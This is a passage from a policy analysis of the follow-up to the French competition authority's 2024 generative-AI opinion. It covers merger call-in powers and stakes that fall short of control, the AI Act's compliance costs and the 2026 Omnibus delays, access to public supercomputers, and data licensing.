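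HSF Kramer's *France raises merger control thresholds* (2026) reported in June that nobody had yet tabled a bill to create that power, and there has been no sign of one since. France has therefore reduced the number of deals it reviews without adding the power meant to complement that change. On 30 November 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence's *Un plus grand nombre d’opérations de concentration dans le commerce de détail* (2026) announced that more retail mergers in the overseas territories would need prior review, but this extension of merger control concerns a different problem.

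Article 22 is still used for AI deals because other countries have call-in powers. In 2024 Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, a start-up whose software divides work among GPUs. EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* notes that Run:ai's revenue was negligible, but Italy called the deal in and referred it to the Commission, which cleared it. Nvidia is nevertheless challenging the referral in the EU's General Court. In its application, published on EUR-Lex, Nvidia objects to Italy's "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers".

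Boyce and Crofts (2025), in *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle*, reported that France was one of nine countries that the court allowed to support the Commission in the case. At the hearing in March 2026, judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts, according to Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*. If Nvidia wins, the Autorité could no longer count on referring small mergers to the Commission, though a French call-in power might still let it review them itself.

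### Stakes that give no control

Even if France adopts the call-in power, it will probably not solve the problem behind proposal 10. The Autorité designed the power for mergers, and a stake without decisive influence is not a merger under French law. In the hypothetical deal, the Autorité could call in the 15% stake only if it first showed that the board seat, the cloud clause and the other links together gave the investor control.

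The reviews of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI show how much that test matters. On 28 June 2024, the day of the French opinion, the Commission announced that it could not review the partnership as a merger because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. The CMA applies a lower standard, material influence. It decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had held such influence since 2019 but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to investigate. German law also covers influence short of control, and Germany's competition authority had concluded in 2023 that the partnership was a merger but lacked a sufficient link to Germany.

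None of the three authorities got as far as assessing the partnership's effect on competition, so their decisions don't show that it was harmless. A German-style test would let the Autorité assess such partnerships more often. The Autorité has not proposed one, and introducing one would require a change in the law.

The Commission's revision of its merger guidelines won't fill the gap either, because guidelines explain how the Commission assesses the mergers it reviews and can't extend the Merger Regulation to other investments. The revision was still under discussion in *Concurrence vs. souveraineté*, a round table published in October 2026 (Delaunay and Portmann, 2026), where participants mostly debated whether merger policy should also serve aims such as European resilience.

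There is also no sign that the Commission has added the question from proposal 10 to the Article 14 template, which the Autorité cited in its version of 27 October 2023. The Autorité seems to have dropped the idea too. Recommendation 2 of its 2026 opinion asks for "particular vigilance" about large digital companies' investments in, and partnerships with, competing developers of AI agents. The opinion's recommendations mention neither Article 14 nor any other reporting duty. This is a step back from 2024, because it is hard to monitor agreements whose terms are secret.

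The partnerships have since changed. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, OpenAI now has computing agreements with Microsoft, Google, Amazon, CoreWeave and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. A developer with that many suppliers depends less on any one of them. But most start-ups have far less bargaining power than OpenAI, so its contracts are a poor guide to theirs.

### Objections from start-ups and investors

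Many companies that answered the Autorité's 2026 consultation considered partnerships good for competition, because they help developers without a large ecosystem of their own to reach users. This is a good argument against banning partnerships or presuming them harmful, but the Autorité has suggested neither. A reporting duty would still allow partnerships, and under proposal 10 the gatekeeper would have to report them.

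Start-ups and their investors have more to fear from a call-in power. Venture capital funds often recover their money by selling a start-up to a larger company, and a buyer will pay less if an authority may intervene at its discretion. According to a legal commentary on LexBlog, the power is likely to make deals more complex and less certain, and to give opponents of a deal more ways to prompt an intervention. At the round table, Alexia Delahousse, legal director of the French financial technology company Qonto, was glad that its acquisitions fell below the thresholds and could go ahead quickly. Simonetta Giordano, a lawyer who advises investors, stressed that they need to understand the process in advance.

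The Autorité answers by pointing to the design of the power, especially the turnover threshold and the short time limits. It also estimates that the higher notification thresholds would have spared about 800 companies, many of them small or medium-sized, from notifying between 2018 and 2022. The Balanced Economy Project's *Submission to French Competition Authority on below-threshold mergers*, sent with other civil society groups, argues that the power is needed against "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a small one to eliminate a future competitor.

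The strongest reply is that the Autorité can already challenge small deals. Doctolib, a French platform for booking medical appointments, bought its rival MonDocteur in 2018, when the deal was too small to need approval. On 6 November 2025 the Autorité ruled that the purchase had been an abuse of Doctolib's dominant position. Mondaq's *French Competition Authority for the first time sanctions below-threshold deal* describes the decision as adding to merging companies' uncertainty. The fine for the purchase itself was only €50,000 because the law had been unclear before *Towercast*, but later buyers can't expect the same leniency. Companies could plan more easily for a call-in decision within a few weeks or months than for an antitrust case seven years later, provided the call-in power also limited later challenges to deals that the Autorité had cleared or chosen not to call in.

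Start-ups also have interests on both sides. Maya Noël, who runs France Digitale, told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that its members include innovative companies and venture capital funds. The funds want large companies to be free to buy, while a start-up that competes with a large company's partner may want someone to examine the deal. Proposal 10 would put very little burden on either group, but it would do little for these start-ups unless the template covered contract terms such as exclusivity clauses and veto rights. Those terms are often not public, while the largest stakes usually are.

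## Applying the AI Act, opening public computing power and sharing data

A start-up needs a large investor less if it can comply with the law cheaply and get computing power and data elsewhere. Proposal 3 concerns the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act, proposals 5 to 7 concern public supercomputers, and proposals 8 and 9 concern data.

### How the AI Act could favour large companies

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, a category that covers most foundation models. Article 53 requires the developer of such a model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

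Much of this work costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. A cost of €300,000 would be 3% of annual revenue for a start-up that earns €10 million a year, and 0.0003% for a company that earns €100 billion. The start-up may also have to hire its first lawyer, while the large company already has hundreds.

In 2026, several companies told the Autorité de la concurrence that compliance costs were high and could favour established companies. One of them complained about privacy, copyright and competition law as well as AI rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the burden comes from the AI Act, and the Autorité cited no estimate.

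In the second half of proposal 3, the Autorité asked the authorities to stop the largest companies from misusing the Act. It was particularly concerned about the exemption for open-source models, because companies use that label for very different things. A company could publish a model's weights, keep tight control through the licence and still claim the exemption.

The exemption is narrower than the 2024 opinion suggests in its overview of the Act. Article 53(2) removes only the duties to keep documentation and to inform companies that build on the model. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. A model that poses a "systemic risk" gets no exemption, and the Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The largest companies therefore can't use the exemption for their most powerful models, though they might for smaller ones.

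### Guidelines, delays and supervisors

The Commission tightened the exemption in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model for free. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies above a certain number of users. This matters for Meta, whose Llama licence in 2024 restricted commercial use in applications with more than 700 million users. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they make the exemption much harder to misuse.

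They also help companies that fine-tune somebody else's model. Such a company generally takes on a model provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning normally uses far less.

The AI Office's code of practice, also from July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Mistral AI, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. But Mistral, a young model developer, had joined dozens of large, established European companies that month in asking the EU to pause the Act for two years.

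The EU granted much of that delay in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the Act and acknowledges that compliance had become "heavier than expected". It attributes this to late technical standards and preparations by national authorities that were also late. Standards matter most to small companies, which would otherwise have to work out what a general legal requirement means in practice on their own.

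Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of the high-risk rules the most consequential change. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates, which appear below with the changes most relevant to competition.

| Change | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late | Companies of every size |
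| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, 12 months late | Companies of every size |
| Simpler quality management for high-risk systems | All small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs); previously only the very smallest |
| Priority access to the AI Office's regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under supervision | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| A softer duty to train staff in AI | Companies of every size, but the old duty weighed most on small ones |
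| The AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model | Companies that make both models and applications |

Small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the SME definition but have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) says that including them closes a gap, because growing companies used to lose support as soon as they exceeded the SME limits. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments in the Act's text, shows that the Act's opening article, on its purpose, now mentions small mid-caps alongside SMEs.

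ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) welcomes the changes as addressing several of its members' concerns about disproportionate rules. ACT is a trade association for app developers, but it isn't a neutral source on what small companies need. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of its funding.

The delay does little for companies that train foundation models, because the high-risk rules mostly concern applications. The duties in Article 53 have applied to new models since August 2025. A start-up that sells recruitment software gains 16 months to comply, as does a large competitor.

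Two of the changes may favour established companies. According to Lewis Silkin, systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to meet certain transparency rules for AI-generated content, while newer systems must comply at once. The second change, the new division of supervision, is permanent. OpenAI deals mainly with the AI Office over an application built on its own model, whereas a start-up that builds a similar application on OpenAI's model remains under national authorities. However, a large company may find it harder to resist a single EU supervisor with enough staff.

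France has divided national supervision among several authorities, including the data protection authority CNIL and the media regulator Arcom, although Proposal 3 refers to a single competent authority. The economy ministry's enterprise directorate and the DGCCRF coordinate them. In the Autorité de la concurrence's 2026 consultation, companies cited the number of authorities as a burden in itself, and most respondents wanted closer coordination. The Autorité included closer coordination in its fourth recommendation.

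The Autorité has no general role in enforcing the AI Act, but Article 74 requires the bodies that do to report every year to the Commission and national competition authorities any information that may be relevant to competition law. The DGCCRF, which also handles unfair contract practices, is well placed to notice problems. Assessing how the Act affects competition would be the most direct way to carry out proposal 3, but there is no sign that the AI Office or the French authorities have done so.

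### What open weights leave out

Proposal 7 also concerns openness, as a condition for using public supercomputers. The Autorité wanted to prioritise the projects with the most open strategy, and pointed to the AI Act's definition as a basis for the criteria.

A fully open model comes with its weights, architecture, training code and training data, so another team can follow the whole process. Most commercial developers publish only the weights, and often only those of their smaller models. In 2024 Mistral AI had released several open-weight models but kept Mistral Large, its most powerful, closed.

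When a model's weights are published, a hospital can fine-tune it on medical records without paying for the original training. A rival that wants to build a new model, possibly with a different size or architecture, has to train its own weights, which requires data, working training code and many chips. One company told the Autorité de la concurrence that existing weights were only marginally useful for building a new model.

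That probably slightly understates their value. A developer can use an existing model to generate training examples for a new one, if the licence allows it. In 2023, Stanford researchers showed the potential of this approach with Alpaca, a version of Llama that they fine-tuned on text from an OpenAI model. Generating the text cost less than $600. An open-weight model can generate training text in the same way, though the new developer still needs a base model and the computing power to train it.

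The AI Act's definition is a weak basis for proposal 7 because Article 53(2) requires public weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not training code or data. A company could train a model on a public machine, meet that definition and give future competitors very little help with training. But a start-up that has to publish its data and methods under stricter criteria may find it harder to raise money. A sensible compromise would be to require more openness from projects that receive more free computing time.

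The EU has attached conditions to some computing time. Its Large AI Grand Challenge divided 8 million computing hours among four start-ups chosen in June 2024. The winners had to publish their research or release their models under a licence for non-commercial use. Such a licence would not count as open source under the Commission's 2025 guidelines. It is unclear whether France has adopted common openness criteria for its own machines.

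### New machines and who may use them

The French and European authorities have done much more about proposal 5, which asks for continued investment in supercomputers. Jean Zay, the main French public machine for AI research, received 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips in an extension that cost about €40 million. Before the opinion, France had already planned the extension for June 2024. It officially opened the extended machine in May 2025.

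The Autorité de la concurrence also expected France to get a far larger supercomputer in 2025, then called Jules Verne and now Alice Recoque. EuroHPC, the partnership through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, announced only in November 2025 that the French company Eviden and the American chipmaker AMD would build it. The machine is to perform more than a billion billion operations per second and will cost about €550 million to buy and run over five years. Delivery was to begin in 2026.

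The EU has meanwhile created AI factories, which combine a supercomputer with technical support for companies and researchers. By October 2025 it had selected 19, including one in France led by GENCI, the national supercomputing agency. EuroHPC offers start-ups and SMEs three kinds of free access:

- up to 5,000 GPU-hours for beginners
- up to 50,000 GPU-hours for companies with some experience
- more than 50,000 GPU-hours for large projects, after a fuller evaluation

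A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. At an illustrative price of €2.50 an hour, 50,000 GPU-hours are worth €125,000, well below the largest cloud credits that Google offered in 2024. But public computing time doesn't tie a start-up to a commercial cloud as cloud credits can. Public centres also help users optimise their code, which can matter as much as the chips to a small team.

In Proposal 6, the Autorité had instead wanted companies to pay for access to public computing power under open and non-discriminatory terms, with priority for research. It thought their fees could help pay for new chips. Free access is more useful to a young company with little cash, but somebody has to choose among the applicants. A published price would be easier to apply equally, though it might favour the companies that need public support least.

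EuroHPC's rules have allowed commercial use at market prices since 2021, for up to 20% of the EU's share of computing time. This cap protects research in much the way the Autorité had in mind. Users of French national machines traditionally get free access in return for publishing their results, which suits academics better than companies with trade secrets. It is unclear whether the government or the operators have studied a general paid scheme for these machines.

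The Commission also plans to have four or five larger sites, called AI gigafactories, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest. In July 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence still described the €20 billion for them as money the EU aimed to raise. It also cited an estimate that AI data centres worldwide could need €4,500 billion of investment between 2025 and 2030. The €20 billion would be less than 0.5% of that.

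### What one machine can train

Published training figures help estimate what these machines could do. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million GPU-hours on a version of the H100 made for export to China. Meta reported 30.8 million H100-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is about 350 million GPU-hours on H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed.

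The table divides these totals by the number of chips at each site. For Jean Zay, it counts only the new H100s. It also includes JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 Nvidia chips that is in the same class as Alice Recoque.

| Site | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1, largest version | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay extension (1,456 chips) | 80 days | 2.4 years | 27 years |
| JUPITER (about 24,000 chips) | 5 days | 54 days | 20 months |
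| Planned gigafactory (100,000 chips) | 1 day | 13 days | 5 months |

These figures are rough because they count every chip as an H100, although newer ones are faster, and exclude failed runs and earlier experiments. They also apply only if one project has the whole machine to itself. A public supercomputer has to serve hundreds of projects, and other users, such as climate researchers, would probably object if a start-up occupied JUPITER for two months.

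Jean Zay is an alternative to the commercial cloud for fine-tuning and training small models. Researchers from the engineering school CentraleSupélec used it to train CroissantLLM, a bilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. It can also train an efficient mid-sized model if the operator grants an unusually large share of the machine. It had far too little computing power to train the most powerful models of 2025, and even Alice Recoque will probably not make training such models possible.

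Public computing centres are less suited to inference than to training because they grant computing time for a few weeks or months, whereas a commercial service has to answer its users every day. One company told the Autorité de la concurrence that many French start-ups trained their models on a public supercomputer and then turned to private providers, including Amazon, to run them. Public centres also help with a shrinking share of what developers need. In 2026 the Autorité cited an estimate that inference would take about two-thirds of AI computing power that year, up from one-third in 2023.

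In 2024, companies told the Autorité that computing power should become easier to access as more chipmakers competed with Nvidia. That would weaken the case for public spending on it. But respondents to the 2026 consultation confirmed that the barriers identified two years earlier remained, including the need for computing power. The 2026 opinion nevertheless contains no recommendation on supercomputers, perhaps because it concerns AI agents, which companies can build on other developers' models.

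### Licences and French-language data

In Proposal 8, the Autorité de la concurrence asked public authorities to encourage rights holders to set prices according to how developers use their content. It thought volume and descriptive value mattered most for training a general model, so one newspaper's archive adds little. For fine-tuning, specialised data such as medical records are worth more. A chatbot that answers questions about today's news needs recent articles, and a newspaper can reasonably charge much more for that use.

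Mistral AI's agreement with the news agency Agence France-Presse, announced in January 2025, follows this logic. It lets Mistral's chatbot use the agency's articles in its answers but does not cover model training. It also shows that a smaller developer can get such a deal. In 2024, OpenAI was the only model developer the Autorité knew of that had reached agreements with press publishers.

The proposal also encourages bundled licences, which would save developers from negotiating with every publisher. If a developer needed 10,000 licences and each cost €500 in legal work, it would spend €5 million before paying for any content. A collective licence could cut that cost sharply. But it would also let rights holders set prices together, so it would help small developers only if the price were reasonable and the terms open to everyone. The Autorité had warned that exclusive agreements, or payments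 too high for competitors to match, could be anticompetitive.

The culture ministry's mission on paying for content, which proposal 8 mentions, reported in 2025. It favoured a licensing market, but talks between AI companies and rights holders that year produced no general agreement. Parliament then turned to the problem of proof. EU copyright law generally allows developers to collect text and data from public websites unless the rights holder objects, but a rights holder who has objected often can't tell whether a developer used the work anyway.

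On 8 April 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would shift part of the burden of proof to AI providers. A court would presume that a provider had used a protected work if there were a plausible sign of it, such as a chatbot reproducing a passage from a novel, and the provider could then try to prove otherwise. The Autorité de la concurrence expected the Assemblée nationale to examine the bill before the end of 2026.

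The bill would strengthen rights holders' position in negotiations, but it doesn't require pricing by use or bundled licences. It could also be harder on small developers than on large companies, because small developers are more likely to lack the records to show what they trained on or the money to settle a claim. Collective licences would become more valuable if the bill passed, because they would give small developers a simple way to avoid such disputes.

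Well-documented public datasets would help for the same reason. In proposal 9, the Autorité suggested that the national library and the national audiovisual institute could open their large collections to developers, under conditions still to be defined. It also wanted more French-language data, because English dominates existing models. Copyright limits what these institutions can release, since others hold the rights to most recent books and broadcasts.

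There has been some progress on sharing data. Common Corpus, a dataset from the French start-up Pleias with support from the culture ministry, grew during 2024 from 500 billion words to about 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The ministry also runs compar:IA, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots, and publishes the questions and votes, most of them in French. Such data are useful for fine-tuning and hard to collect from web pages. It is less clear how much material the national library and the audiovisual institute have opened to developers on equal terms.
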